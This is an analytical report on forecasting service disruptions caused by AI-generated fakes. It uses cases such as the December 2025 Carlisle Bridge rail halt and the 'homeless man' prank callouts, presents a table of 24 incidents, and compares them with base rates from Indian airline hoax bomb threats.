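# Forecasting real-world operational disruptions caused by synthetic media

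## What counts as an operational disruption caused by synthetic media?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or documents that someone has made or altered with generative AI to pass as real. Most affect only the people who see or hear them, but a few cause an operational disruption, which is a halt, closure, evacuation, false public alert or redeployment of staff at an organisation that runs a service. For example, a railway may hold its trains, a school may clear its building or a police force may send out officers. Forecasting these disruptions means estimating how many will happen in a given period and how bad they will be. Forecasters have few documented cases, so they also use the longer record of hoaxes, databases of AI incidents and fairly simple statistics. Any estimate depends on what counts as a disruption, and a case from the north of England raises most of the difficulties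 in deciding that.

### Carlisle Bridge, December 2025

At 23:23 on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), police received reports of a loud explosion near the town of Carnforth, and someone on a village's neighbourhood chat asked whether the nuclear power station at Heysham was on fire. Nobody reported injuries or damage.

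Soon afterwards, a picture of Carlisle Bridge, which carries a railway line through Lancaster, began to circulate on social media. The copy in PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* shows a brick viaduct at night with part of its wall down, debris on the ground and a large hole in the foreground. Network Rail, which operates Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail immediately stopped all services over the bridge while engineers inspected it. The bridge was intact, and the line fully reopened at around 02:00. The halt affected 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. Several headlines said the trains were cancelled, but the text of 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo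 of damaged UK bridge* says they were delayed.

Nobody has shown that AI made the picture. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS (2025) wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* that AI was suspected but the picture's origin was still unverified. The British Transport Police knew of the incident but did not open an investigation.

### Five steps and a product

Every event of this kind has the same five steps: someone makes a fake, it spreads, it reaches a person who can change an operation, that person acts, and the service resumes. At Lancaster, an unknown person made the fake, it spread on social media, Network Rail staff stopped the trains, and service resumed after engineers carried out an inspection.

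The number of disruptions to expect in a period follows from the steps up to the decision to act:

expected disruptions = attempts × chance that a fake reaches a decision-maker × chance that the decision-maker then acts

An attempt here is any fake that shows something an operator would have to deal with if it were real. The maker need not have had the operator in mind, so the Carlisle Bridge picture counts even though nobody knows what its maker wanted. "Expected" means the statistical average over many such periods, so the answer can be a fraction. To use invented figures, if people make 10,000 such fakes in a year, one in 500 reaches a decision-maker, and decision-makers act on one in ten of those, the expected number is two disruptions a year. The formula leaves out the return to service because that affects how long a disruption lasts, not whether it happens.

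Splitting the estimate separates factors that can move in opposite directions. Cheaper image tools raise the number of attempts, but by themselves they do little to change the chance that a duty controller stops a train. That chance depends on the operator's procedures and on what else the controller can check. *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), a written parliamentary answer from a British transport minister, says that staff caution trains, suspend movements and send someone to look, while others compare the report with drivers' accounts, CCTV and structural monitoring. By his account, Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public, and did not need to believe it was real to stop the trains.

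A fake image from Queensland reached decision-makers but apparently did not disrupt operations. On 16 August 2025, hours after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake, a Facebook user posted a picture of a road bridge near Maryborough with its deck hanging in the river and said the road was closed. Wise (2025), in *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, reports that the local council already had a flood camera on the bridge that published an image every 30 minutes. The council told residents to check the camera, and Wise mentions no real closure. The camera is the obvious explanation for the different outcomes, but two cases cannot prove it.

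Both fakes followed an earthquake, when decision-makers are surely more willing to act on a picture of a broken bridge. The chances in the formula therefore have to be averages over the times when fakes actually arrive. In the invented example, 20 fakes a year reach a decision-maker. Suppose 15 arrive on ordinary days, when the chance of action is 1 in 30, and five arrive just after an earthquake or a storm, when it is 3 in 10. The ordinary days contribute 0.5 disruptions a year and the bad days 1.5, for the same total of two as before. A forecaster who had measured the chance of action only on ordinary days would have predicted two-thirds of a disruption, a third of the right answer.

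### Three tests for inclusion

A case counts as an operational disruption caused by synthetic media if the material was synthetic, an operation changed, and without the material the operation would not have changed when it did.

Requiring the material to be synthetic excludes recycled footage, which is real material reused with a false place, date or caption. Strictly, it also excludes a picture altered by hand in ordinary photo software. The Carlisle Bridge picture probably counts as synthetic. A BBC reporter visited the bridge, which was undamaged, and the BBC ran the picture through a chatbot and identified signs of AI generation. Naomi Owusu, who heads a live-publishing company, noticed unnaturally intense light, fallen stones that looked too fresh and the absence of a metal fence that normally stands there. She added that none of these details alone proved the picture fake. They are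 also better evidence that the picture was false than of how it was made.

A chatbot's opinion on whether an image is synthetic is weaker evidence than it seems. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) records that the chatbot Grok told users an AI-generated image of an injured man in a railway carriage appeared to be a genuine photo. Professional fact-checkers can be uncertain too. In *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*, Full Fact wrote that it was difficult to be certain about any given image, even though an expert's opinion and a Google label both pointed to AI. It is therefore sensible to keep suspected cases and weight each by the probability that it is synthetic, so that ten cases at 80% count as eight.

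It is easy to tell that an operation changed when trains stop. It is harder when only staff are affected, because they spend much of their time on false alarms anyway. Police officers who rush to a house because of a prank picture of an intruder, as PetaPixel describes in Yonkers, New York, have been redeployed, because they are no longer available for other calls. A council employee who writes a post denying a rumour is doing ordinary communications work. On this reading, the Queensland bridge case does not count as a disruption.

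The causal requirement takes the most judgement. At Lancaster, the earthquake was a rival explanation because it was itself a reason to inspect the bridge. But Network Rail stopped services when it learned of the picture, 67 minutes after the tremor, and neither the minister in the answer nor the company in its statements attributed the halt to the earthquake itself. Engineers might have inspected the bridge in daylight anyway, but the halt at 00:30 would still count because the test concerns the change that took place at that time.

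A case can pass all three tests even if an older method would have caused the same disruption. A hoaxer could probably have stopped the trains without AI, because if Network Rail treats a picture like a phone call, a convincing phone call might have been enough. That possibility matters for the separate question of whether AI adds to the total number of disruptions or only replaces one kind of hoax with another.

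### Bellaire High School, November 2025

On the morning of 10 November 2025, a fire alarm went off at Bellaire High School in Texas. Students and staff stood outside in 50-degree weather (10°C) for more than two hours, according to the school's student newspaper, the Three Penny Press (2025). The newspaper reports that the alarm went off at about 8:10, while Lodhia (2025), in *AI-generated photo of fake fire at Bellaire High School, prompts panic*, reports that it went off just after nine. According to Lodhia, the principal told parents that there was smoke in the athletic wing, and a picture of the school on fire then spread through social media and messaging apps. Parents called the police and the school district. At 9:49, the police posted on Facebook that there was no fire and that the picture was AI-generated, according to Gizmodo's *AI Photo of Fake Fire Causes Panic at Texas High School*.

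A refrigerant leak in the air-conditioning system set off the alarm, but much of the coverage blurred this. The radio station KTRH's *Bellaire Highschool Evacuated Due To AI Hoax* (2025) blames the hoax in its headline but attributes the evacuation to an air-conditioning leak in its text. The headline of Click2Houston's *AI-generated photo of Bellaire High School engulfed in flames* (2025) said the picture prompted the emergency response, although the article says crews were responding to a commercial fire alarm. *AI-Generated Fake Fire Image Causes Panic at Texas High School* (2025), a software-written summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes "confusion and emergency responses" to the hoax.

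The police called the picture of Bellaire's school on fire AI-generated, and an evacuation is a change of operation, but the case fails the test of cause because the district attributed the alarm to the leak. *A social media post showed a Texas high school on fire* (Good Morning America, 2025) reports that neither the police nor the district would confirm when the picture began to circulate, but this matters little given the district's explanation. The picture also doesn't seem to have kept anyone outside for longer. The principal wrote that the building could not reopen until the fire department gave the all-clear, and the department's hazardous-materials team had a real leak to measure.

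The picture added only calls from parents, which took up time at the police and the district. No account describes staff leaving other duties to handle them. A forecaster who trusted the headlines would have recorded the evacuation, which lasted more than two hours and involved fire engines, as a disruption caused by the picture, when the cause was a faulty cooling system.

### Fraud, reputation and persuasion

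Harms from synthetic media that do not disrupt operations fall outside the count, even when they are larger. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, reports on the 2024 theft from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked colleagues and sent the fraudsters 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers, yet the firm stated that its business operations were not affected. Impersonation fraud can succeed without interrupting any service, and it usually works better if nobody notices. It is better measured by money lost, and a forecaster would learn little about either fraud or disruption from a count that combined it with halted trains and emptied schools.

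Reputational harm also needs to be distinguished from operational disruption. If a faked recording damages a head teacher's reputation and causes the school to close for a day, only the closure counts as a disruption.

Persuasion works by a different mechanism. Oxley, in *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, observes that "disinformation" usually brings to mind long, complex political influence campaigns, and he treats the Lancaster picture as something else. If a campaign works, it influences many people a little at a time. No single person's decision turns it into an event, so a formula built around reaching a decision-maker does not apply.

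### The forecaster's terms

After sorting the cases, a forecaster who wants a numerical estimate for next year starts with a reference class, the set of past events they treat as similar to the one in question. For Carlisle Bridge, the class might be fake pictures of damaged railway bridges, of which there are very few, or all false reports of danger on a railway, of which there are many, most without a picture. The narrow class resembles the event more closely, but the wide one has enough cases to calculate with. Much of the disagreement about forecasts in this field comes from that choice.

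The base rate is how often events of the class occur, per year or per unit of something else. For example, the British Geological Survey detects between 200 and 300 British earthquakes a year, but people feel only about 20 to 30 of them, according to the Jersey Evening Post. A forecast of about two felt earthquakes next month is therefore a reasonable start, even without any knowledge of geology. If the question were about detected earthquakes, the forecast would be ten times higher.

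A fair rate divides the number of events by exposure, such as miles driven for road accidents. For synthetic media, exposure could be the number of fakes made, trains run or emergency calls taken, and the choice can change the conclusion. If railway halts caused by fakes double while the number of fakes grows tenfold, the rate per fake falls by four-fifths, but the railway has twice as many halts to deal with. Trains are also far easier to count than fakes.

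Severity is the size of a single disruption, measured in service hours, staff hours or money. The Carlisle Bridge disruption lasted about an hour and a half, at a time of night when the line carries mainly freight and sleeper trains. The railway expert Tony Miles told the BBC that sleeper trains generally run slowly, so they have some leeway to make up lost time. The same picture at eight in the morning would still have caused one disruption, but a much more severe one.

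Disruptions can become more frequent without becoming more severe. Trespass incidents on the railway rose by 117%, from 6,415 in 2014/15 to 13,921 in 2025/26, according to figures the British government gave to Moylan in *Written Question*. After inflation, the estimated cost of the resulting delays rose by 83%, from £46.7 million to £85.5 million, so the average cost per incident fell from roughly £7,300 to £6,100.

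## Which disruptions have been documented since 2023?

Twenty-four cases up to early December 2026 pass the three tests, and most are small. In 17, the only change was that police officers, firefighters or other staff went somewhere they would not otherwise have gone. Fakes stopped trains once and closed one named school.

A case here is one place, or one group of places that responded together, where an organisation changed what it was doing. Counting cases is complicated because people can copy a single joke in many towns within days. Each place with a reported response has its own row in the table below, though some reports name only a country. A second set of totals counts each wave of copying once.

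### Emergency calls and searches

In the autumn of 2025, pranksters used image generators to add a dishevelled stranger to a photo of a doorstep or living room, then sent it to a friend or relative. Najib (2025), in *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*, reports that they recorded the recipient's panic and posted it for "likes". Some recipients called the police. In Yonkers this had happened "a few times" by mid-October, and officers responded with lights and sirens. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, investigated three incidents, including one in which the caller thought a relative had picked up a hitchhiker who was now threatening them. The largest reported response was in Fountain, Colorado, where a mother reported an intruder on 15 October. Police sent ten officers and several detectives before learning that her adult daughter had sent the picture (Particle.news,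 *Fountain Police Mobilize After AI ‘Homeless Man’ Prank Triggers False Burglary Call*).

Ireland's police, the gardaí, also responded to hoax burglaries. OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* groups 18 press articles into one entry. OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) covers Britain and the United States, and OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025) records the same prank. That makes six rows in the table, but the number of callouts was much higher. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, cites police who said that worried parents had called them out dozens of times.

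The police in these cases probably never had to decide whether an image was real. A frightened person phoned them to report a break-in they believed was real, and Salem police captain John Burke told Najib's programme that officers have to treat every such call as potentially real. Software that detects fake images would not help a dispatcher who only hears the caller's voice.

Two other cases also began with a frightened relative. In April 2026, a man in Qinghai, in western China, used AI to make a photo of himself in the Yellow River so that his wife would think he was attempting suicide. Police launched a full-scale search and later detained him, according to OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai*. In November 2025, a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, received a call from her mother's number. The caller claimed to be threatening her mother with a gun,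 and a voice in the background sounded like her mother's. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) reports that police tracked the phone and pulled over a car. City officials called it an AI scam, but a background voice on a call leaves little to examine, so the use of AI is best treated as suspected.

A false report in St Petersburg, Florida, looks similar but fails the test of cause, because the accusation was serious enough that the police would presumably have sent the same people without the synthetic picture. On 7 October 2025, a woman told police that a man had broken into her home and sexually battered her, and she used a ChatGPT-generated picture of him. AI Incident Database (2026) records that the police sent officers, rescue staff and a detective, and found the picture, dated before the alleged attack, in a deleted folder. She later pleaded no contest to false reporting.

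Wildlife fakes have forced Indian authorities into rescue operations several times, according to The Star's *‘Tiger Tiger, burning bright’*, which describes only one case in detail. In September 2025, a 22-year-old journalism student in Lucknow, northern India, added a leopard to a selfie on his balcony and shared it on WhatsApp. The forest department sent out nine teams, who patrolled for hours and checked CCTV footage before the authorities traced the picture to him.

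On 23 October 2025, police and animal control officers in Newark, New Jersey, spent much of the early afternoon looking for monkeys after the city received a tip on 311, its non-emergency line. The tip included a photo of several monkeys near the dumpsters of an apartment complex. Officials thought the photo was likely AI-generated (Queally, 2025, *Apparent AI-generated photos send Newark police on monkey manhunt*). Animal control had responded to a similar report the day before, so the photo may not have been the only reason for the search.

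The town of Onagawa in northern Japan posted a false bear warning on X on the evening of 25 November 2025, with a picture from a resident. The resident's colleague had made the picture as a prank, according to Kumamap, a website that maps bear sightings. Bears had killed a record 13 people in Japan that year, according to The Standard's *Japan town retracts latest AI bear image*, and the town said in its apology that it had given priority to warning residents.

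Accidents are just as easy to fake. On 26 April 2025, four fire trucks went to a supposed vehicle fire in Manila after someone sent firefighters a photo, and the AI Incident Database records that they found the vehicle intact. In Jabalpur, in central India, an 18-year-old posted AI-generated videos of aircraft making emergency landings on railway tracks and in fields, hoping to gain followers and money. Free Press Journal's *18-Year-Old Jabalpur Youth Arrested For Creating Fake AI Plane Crash Videos* reports that officers from four police stations searched all night after one of the videos appeared. Police arrested him and released footage of his apology.

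The record is probably least complete for swatting, which means making a false emergency report to bring armed police to a place. Torswats, a user or channel on the messaging app Telegram, sold swatting calls and uploaded recordings of calls made with computer-generated voices. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*, some of the calls led to lockdowns, searches or armed responses, but nobody has identified the voice tool. It may have been ordinary text-to-speech software. The table counts the operation as one case in 2023, when it became public.

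Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters are increasingly using synthetic voices and sound effects. In a 2026 survey co-run by APCO, an association for emergency-communications staff, most call centres that responded had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year, and reporting was fragmented. If even a small share of those calls used synthetic voices, the three voice cases in the table are a small fraction of the real number.

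### Schools

On 5 January 2026, someone sent Johannesburg's emergency services a picture showing Orlando West High School in Soweto on fire. Crews went to the school and found no fire, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1605* (2026). The press accounts in that entry attribute the picture to a youngster.

Threats are more common than fires. Students at Kingston Community Schools in Michigan used AI and another student's photo to make a threat against the high school, according to the local radio station WGRD. Police increased their presence at the schools on Monday 20 October 2025. CBS News' *Threat made against Michigan school was generated using AI, officials say* reports that police identified the students responsible.

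Southside High School in Youngsville, Louisiana, went into shelter-in-place after officers based there learned at about 1 p.m. of a picture in which a student seemed to be aiming a gun beside one of the school's windows. The student later admitted that the picture was AI-generated, and police charged the student with terrorizing. Radio station KPEL reports that when the district announced there had been no gun, several parents disputed this online because they had seen the picture.

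The case in the table with the weakest evidence of synthetic media comes from Colorado in January 2026. At least 11 schools received bomb threats by phone and email, and some searched their campuses with bomb-detection teams or started late. MCAC's *Colorado Division of Homeland Security investigates school threats* (2026) mentions only a possible link to AI-generated calls, and the emailed threats could have been written without AI.

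In late August 2026, a second wave of copying began, with social media users posting images and videos of a sinister version of Dr. Seuss's Cat in the Hat lurking near homes and schools. Some posts listed students or schools that it was "coming for". *What to know about the viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend* (Braun-Silva, 2026) reports that police in Grand Junction, Colorado, increased their presence at two schools on 28 August and then arrested a 14-year-old. On 31 August, Assumption High School in Louisville, Kentucky, closed (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend prompts warning from Georgia police*), and local and state police across Kentucky sent more officers to schools (LEX 18, 2026). Police in Jefferson, Georgia, planned extra patrols even though the videos there named no school or date and made no actual threat.

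Assumption is the only closed school named in these reports on the wave, although the headline of Hindustan Times' *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend explained* (2026) refers to schools cancelling classes and OECD's *AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Threats Spark School Lockdowns and Arrests* (2026) refers to closures in the plural. The role of AI is also less certain than the headlines imply, because the reports describe the trend as AI-generated without establishing how anyone made the particular posts that led to each response. A written threat with a list of names might have been enough to prompt the same response. In Ireland, where the same character appeared that August, police told residents that the images were AI-generated, and OECD's *Irish Police Debunk AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Hoax* (2026) mentions no change to any service.

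Arrests are a poor measure of disruption. By early September, police had arrested more than 10 juveniles over the Cat in the Hat posts, according to FOX 4's *Viral ‘Cat in the Hat’ trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas*, yet only four rows in the table come from that wave. In October 2026, a 15-year-old in Florida sent Riverview High School an AI-altered screenshot that made her ex-boyfriend appear to threaten a shooting. Detectives discovered the alteration within a day, according to 快科技's *15岁少女用AI修图* (2026), a Chinese news report. The girl could face up to 15 years in prison, but there is no sign that the school closed or that officers left other duties to guard it.

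Three more fake images involving schools are not in the table for the same reason. A 12-year-old in Bellingham, Washington, admitted making a picture of a gun on campus, MyBellinghamNow's *Bellingham student facing felony charge over AI gun threat* reports. Police in Oak Harbor, also in Washington, immediately declared a "homeless man" picture false, according to Whidbey News-Times' *Police warn of ‘AI Homeless Man Prank’ at school* (2025). In the third case, at Assumption High in Napoleonville, Louisiana, WBRZ's *14-year-old charged with terrorizing after sharing threatening AI-generated photo* quotes officials as saying that nothing happened beyond the initial threat. This case is easy to confuse with the closure at the Louisville school of the same name.

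### Public panic and tourism

In 2026, a Chinese internet user surnamed Ma used AI to make a video showing the glass-bottom bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon, in Hunan Province, breaking apart as people fled, with a caption advising viewers to stay at home. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* records widespread alarm, damage to the region's reputation and Ma's detention, but no closure of the bridge.

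On 24 November 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security included the video in a list of ten typical cases of AI-generated rumours. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes six of them: the video, a man posing as a police officer, a supposed production line for toxic rice, an invented seizure of smuggled rare earths, faked posts by an entertainer and a livestream that used a public figure's likeness without permission. The entertainer case comes closest to a disruption, because the posts falsely claimed that a performance had been cancelled, but the article does not report that any performance was affected. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Causes Public Panic and Police Action in China* (2025) covers similar earlier fakes about accidents that never happened.

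The table excludes all of these cases, even though police acted in each one, because they were investigating a fake because it was false. A case counts as a disruption only if someone acts on the possibility that the material is true. The same test excludes a fake picture of a bridge collapse near Wyoming, Michigan, in November 2026. Dunmire (2026), in *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police*, raises the question of how such fakes could strain the police, but there is no known closure.

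### Airports, hospitals and utilities

In Jabalpur, the only case linked to an airport, the airport's director complained to the police about the videos, but there is no report that flights changed. The table has no cases from ports, hospitals, power, water or telecoms, but nobody has searched those sectors thoroughly enough to rule cases out. A hospital that diverted ambulances for an hour because of a faked call might never appear in the news.

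### The table

"Admitted" means the maker acknowledged making the material. "Found" means the police or another authority concluded that the material was AI-generated or traced it to its maker, often without publishing a method. "Suspected" covers cases with weaker evidence. The Jabalpur and Youngsville cases have no firm dates, so the table gives the month by which each was public. Both count towards 2026, though either could have happened in late 2025.

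| Group | Date | Place | Medium and subject | Who acted | What they did | AI origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2023 | United States | Voice: emergencies at schools and homes | Police, schools | Lockdowns, searches, armed responses | Suspected |
| Emergency | 26 Apr 2025 | Manila, Philippines | Image: burning truck | Fire services | Sent four fire trucks | Suspected |
| Emergency | Sep 2025 | Lucknow, India | Image: leopard | Forest department | Sent nine teams to search | Found |
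| Emergency | Oct 2025 | Ireland | Image: intruder | Police | Went to false burglaries | Found |
| Emergency | Oct 2025 | Britain | Image: intruder | Police | Responded to false alarms | Found |
| Emergency | Oct 2025 | Salem, Massachusetts | Image: intruder | Police | Responded to three incidents | Found |
| Emergency | Oct 2025 | Yonkers, New York | Image: intruder | Police | Sent officers with lights and sirens | Found |
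| Emergency | 15 Oct 2025 | Fountain, Colorado | Image: intruder | Police | Sent ten officers and several detectives | Found |
| Emergency | Oct 2025 | China | Image: intruder | Police | Responded to false alarms | Found |
| Emergency | 23 Oct 2025 | Newark, New Jersey | Image: monkeys | Police, animal control | Searched for much of an afternoon | Suspected |
| Emergency | Nov 2025 | Lawrence, Kansas | Voice: hostage | Police | Tracked a phone and stopped a car | Suspected |
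| Emergency | 25 Nov 2025 | Onagawa, Japan | Image: bear | Town government | Issued a false warning | Admitted |
| Emergency | By Mar 2026 | Jabalpur, India | Video: plane landing in a field | Police | Searched overnight from four stations | Admitted |
| Emergency | Apr 2026 | Qinghai, China | Image: man in a river | Police | Launched a full-scale search | Found |
| Emergency | Apr 2026 | Daejeon, South Korea | Image: escaped wolf | Emergency services | Changed their search and issued alerts, according to OECD | Found |
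| School | 20 Oct 2025 | Kingston, Michigan | Image: threat with a student's photo | Police | Sent more officers to schools | Found |
| School | 5 Jan 2026 | Johannesburg, South Africa | Image: school on fire | Emergency services | Visited the school | Suspected |
| School | Jan 2026 | Colorado, at least 11 schools | Voice: bomb threats | Schools, bomb-detection teams | Searches and delayed starts | Suspected |
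| School | By Jun 2026 | Youngsville, Louisiana | Image: student with a gun | School, police | Shelter-in-place | Admitted |
| School | 28 Aug 2026 | Grand Junction, Colorado | Post: Cat in the Hat | Police | Sent more officers to two schools | Suspected |
| School | 31 Aug 2026 | Louisville, Kentucky | Post: Cat in the Hat | School | Closed | Suspected |
| School | 31 Aug 2026 | Kentucky, several counties | Post: Cat in the Hat | Police | Sent more officers to schools | Suspected |
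| School | About Sep 2026 | Jefferson, Georgia | Video: Cat in the Hat | Police | Planned extra patrols at schools | Suspected |
| Railway | 4 Dec 2025 | Lancaster, England | Image: damaged bridge | Network Rail | Stopped trains for about 90 minutes | Suspected |
| Not counted | 22 May 2023 | Arlington, Virginia | Image: explosion near the Pentagon | None | Share prices dipped, but no service stopped | Suspected |
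| Not counted | 10 Nov 2025 | Bellaire, Texas | Image: school on fire | School, fire department | Evacuated because of a real leak | Found |

### Patterns in the cases

Still images account for 16 of the 24 cases, voice for three and video for two. The other three involve posts whose format the reports do not specify. The count for voice may be low largely because recordings of fake calls usually stay with the police, while fake pictures circulate in public.

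Jokes are the most common motive. At least nine cases began as pranks, including all six "homeless man" cases, and another seven involved threats to schools, some of which may also have been jokes. Money was a motive in three cases: the Torswats calls, the Kansas scam and the Jabalpur videos. The man in Qinghai wanted to frighten his wife, and the motive in the remaining four cases is unclear. No case shows signs of an organised attempt to stop a service, though a capable attacker would also be harder to identify.

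Many of the known makers were young, and several knew the person they deceived. In nine cases, someone who believed the fake alerted the authorities, such as a mother in Colorado or the resident in Onagawa. This affects the second factor in the formula, the chance that a fake reaches a decision-maker, because a picture does not need to spread widely if it goes to one person who will phone the police.

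Only two of the fakes followed a specific real event. The Carlisle Bridge picture followed an earthquake, and another fake followed a wolf's escape in Daejeon. These cases include the only railway halt and one of the two false public alerts, but two cases are too few to establish that real emergencies make fakes more disruptive.

### Counts by year and group

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to early December | Total |
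|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls, searches and alerts | 1 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Schools | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Railways | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Public panic and tourism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 1 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 24 |
| All cases, with each wave counted once | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 16 |

Counting each wave as a single case removes a third of the total. Doubt about AI origin affects the total nearly as much. AI use was admitted in three cases, found in ten and suspected in 11. Weighting each suspected case at an illustrative 60% and treating the others as certain gives 13 + 0.6 × 11, or about 20.

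The list is incomplete because it was built from news searches. Searches for 2023 and 2024 were much thinner than for the next two years, so the lack of cases in 2024 doesn't show that none occurred, and the increase in 2025 is partly a result of more extensive searching. English-language stories are also easier to find than others. Some rows cover many events, such as the threats to 11 Colorado schools or the repeated callouts in Yonkers. The 24 cases are therefore best treated as a minimum for the number of reported disruptions, subject to doubts about whether AI was involved.

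## How often did hoaxes disrupt services before AI could fake the evidence?

Before AI could generate convincing photos, hoaxers disrupted services using only words, and did so in far more than the 24 cases in the table. The fullest counts come from Indian aviation, where the security regulator records hoax bomb threats, and from American schools, where a non-profit group logs false reports of attacks. These counts are a natural first reference class for fakes that stop a service. Both include years when AI image generators were available, but most of these hoaxers sent a written threat or made a phone call without offering any visual evidence. Some of the calls used computer-generated voices, so the school figures include more than older methods.

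### Bomb threats to Indian airlines

Indian ministers have told parliament how many hoax bomb threats airlines received each year since 2020. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Threats to Airlines* (2025) gives the figures up to 2024, and Rediff's *69 Hoax Bomb Threats to Airlines in 2025* (2025) gives the figure for 2025.

| Period | Hoax bomb threats received by airlines |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 |
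| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 71 |
| 2024 | 728 |
| 2025, to 20 July | 69 |

Airlines flew much less during the pandemic, which may explain part of the low counts in 2020 and 2021, but air traffic did not grow tenfold between 2023 and 2024. We found no official total for all of 2025 or for any part of 2026. If threats had continued at the pace of the first 201 days, 2025 would have ended with about 125, a sixth of the 2024 total but still well above 2023.

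The hoaxes have not stopped. On 11 November 2026, a crew member on an Air India flight from Kolkata to Mumbai found a handwritten note in the lavatory that warned of a hijack at 11:10. All 105 passengers had to get off, and the plane left about seven hours late, according to Prokerala's *Air India passenger held over hoax hijack threat on Kolkata-Mumbai flight* (2026).

### Five totals for one year

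The 2024 figure matters most for estimating the trend, but it has five versions. Two come from the airline series. The Week's *Airlines in India reported 809 hoax bomb threats in last five years* (2024), published on 9 December, gives 719, and the count had reached 728 by the end of the year.

The other three totals are larger because they cover more than airlines. Onmanorama's *1,143 hoax bomb threats to flights in 2 yrs* (2024) gives 994 threats up to 13 November and describes them as reported by airlines. However, most of the 266 extra threats must have gone to someone else, probably airports, because its counts for IndiGo (197), Air India (178) and Vistara (151) are lower than the airline series' full-year counts (216, 179 and 153). Aviación al Día's *Indian airlines, airports received 999 hoax bomb threats so far this year* (2024) includes airports and covers one more day. The Week's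 *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) summarises a report by aviation security agencies that gives the highest total, 1,019, for the whole sector over the full year.

| Total for 2024 | Who received the threats | Period | Earlier figure from the same source or series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 719 | Airlines | To early December | 71 in 2023 |
| 728 | Airlines | Full year | 71 in 2023 |
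| 994 | Airlines and probably airports | To 13 November | 122 in 2023 |
| 999 | Airlines and airports | To 14 November | About a tenth as many in 2023 |
| 1,019 | Whole aviation sector | Full year | 330 in 2018–2023 combined |

The choice of total changes the apparent size of the rise. Airlines alone saw a tenfold increase from 2023 to 2024. The wider count rose eightfold, from the 122 that PTC News' *Indian Airlines faced 994 hoax bomb threats in 2024* (2024) gives for 2023 to 994 by mid-November. The security agencies' report compares 2024 with the six years before it, which averaged 55 threats each, so 2024 looks more than 18 times worse than normal. (The Week put the rise at "more than 300 times", which must be a slip, since 1,019 is about three times 330.)

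Mixing the series causes a larger error. A forecaster who compared 1,019 threats in 2024 with 69 in 2025 would conclude that threats had fallen by 93%. Comparing only threats to airlines, and adjusting for the missing months of 2025, gives a fall of about 83%. The forecaster who mixed the series would therefore plan for less than half as many threats.

### October 2024 and November 2026

Of the 1,019 threats, 687 came in October 2024. The next busiest month was June, with 96. Mukherji reports in *India's airlines face uncertainties over fake bomb threats ahead of key holidays* that threats affected more than 120 flights in under two weeks. Vistara diverted a Delhi–London flight to Frankfurt, and two days later one of its Frankfurt flights turned back to Delhi, according to WBHM's *Fake bomb threats disrupt travel for scores of flights on Indian airlines*.

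The wave accounted for only part of the increase. The other eleven months of 2024 had 332 threats, nearly three times the 122 in all of 2023, assuming the two counts have the same scope.

Of the year's threats, 611 came through the social network X, 281 came by email, and the rest were spoken, phoned, written on paper or sent by text message. The Week reports that senders on X mostly created their accounts minutes before posting, hid behind virtual private networks and often tagged several airlines and flights in a single post. One person could therefore threaten many flights at once. This also makes the threats harder to count, because a post that names five flights might be one threat or five.

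Far fewer threats led to a diversion or a grounded plane. The Indian committee that assesses threats judged 8% of those made in 2024, about 80, specific enough to act on. It dismissed 86% as non-specific or hoaxes and did not meet for the remaining 6%. But a senior officer said that security staff carried out at least limited checks in every case. Nearly all of the 1,019 threats therefore caused an operational disruption if redeploying staff counts as one, but perhaps 80 did if a flight has to divert or stay on the ground. This probably explains why the ministry told parliament that the impact on flights was "minimal" while the security agencies called the operational and financial hit "major".

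Europe had a similar wave two years later, this time by email. Hoaxers threatened at least seven flights and a cruise ship on 3 November 2026 and nearly 30 flights on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *New wave of bomb hoaxes hits dozens of flights across Europe* (2026). In Spain, three emails within 20 minutes affected six flights. French fighter jets intercepted a plane flying from Dublin to Rome and escorted it to an air base, and Bulgaria's air force escorted three airliners until they landed. The email to airports in Rome and Milan was plain text, with the subject line "Threat report".

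Europe's air traffic authority nevertheless said the threats caused minimal disruption overall, according to ABC News' *What to know about the hoax bomb threats that targeted flights* (2026). That is plausible, since the wave severely affected passengers on only a few dozen planes, and airlines in Europe operate tens of thousands of flights a day.

### False reports of attacks on American schools

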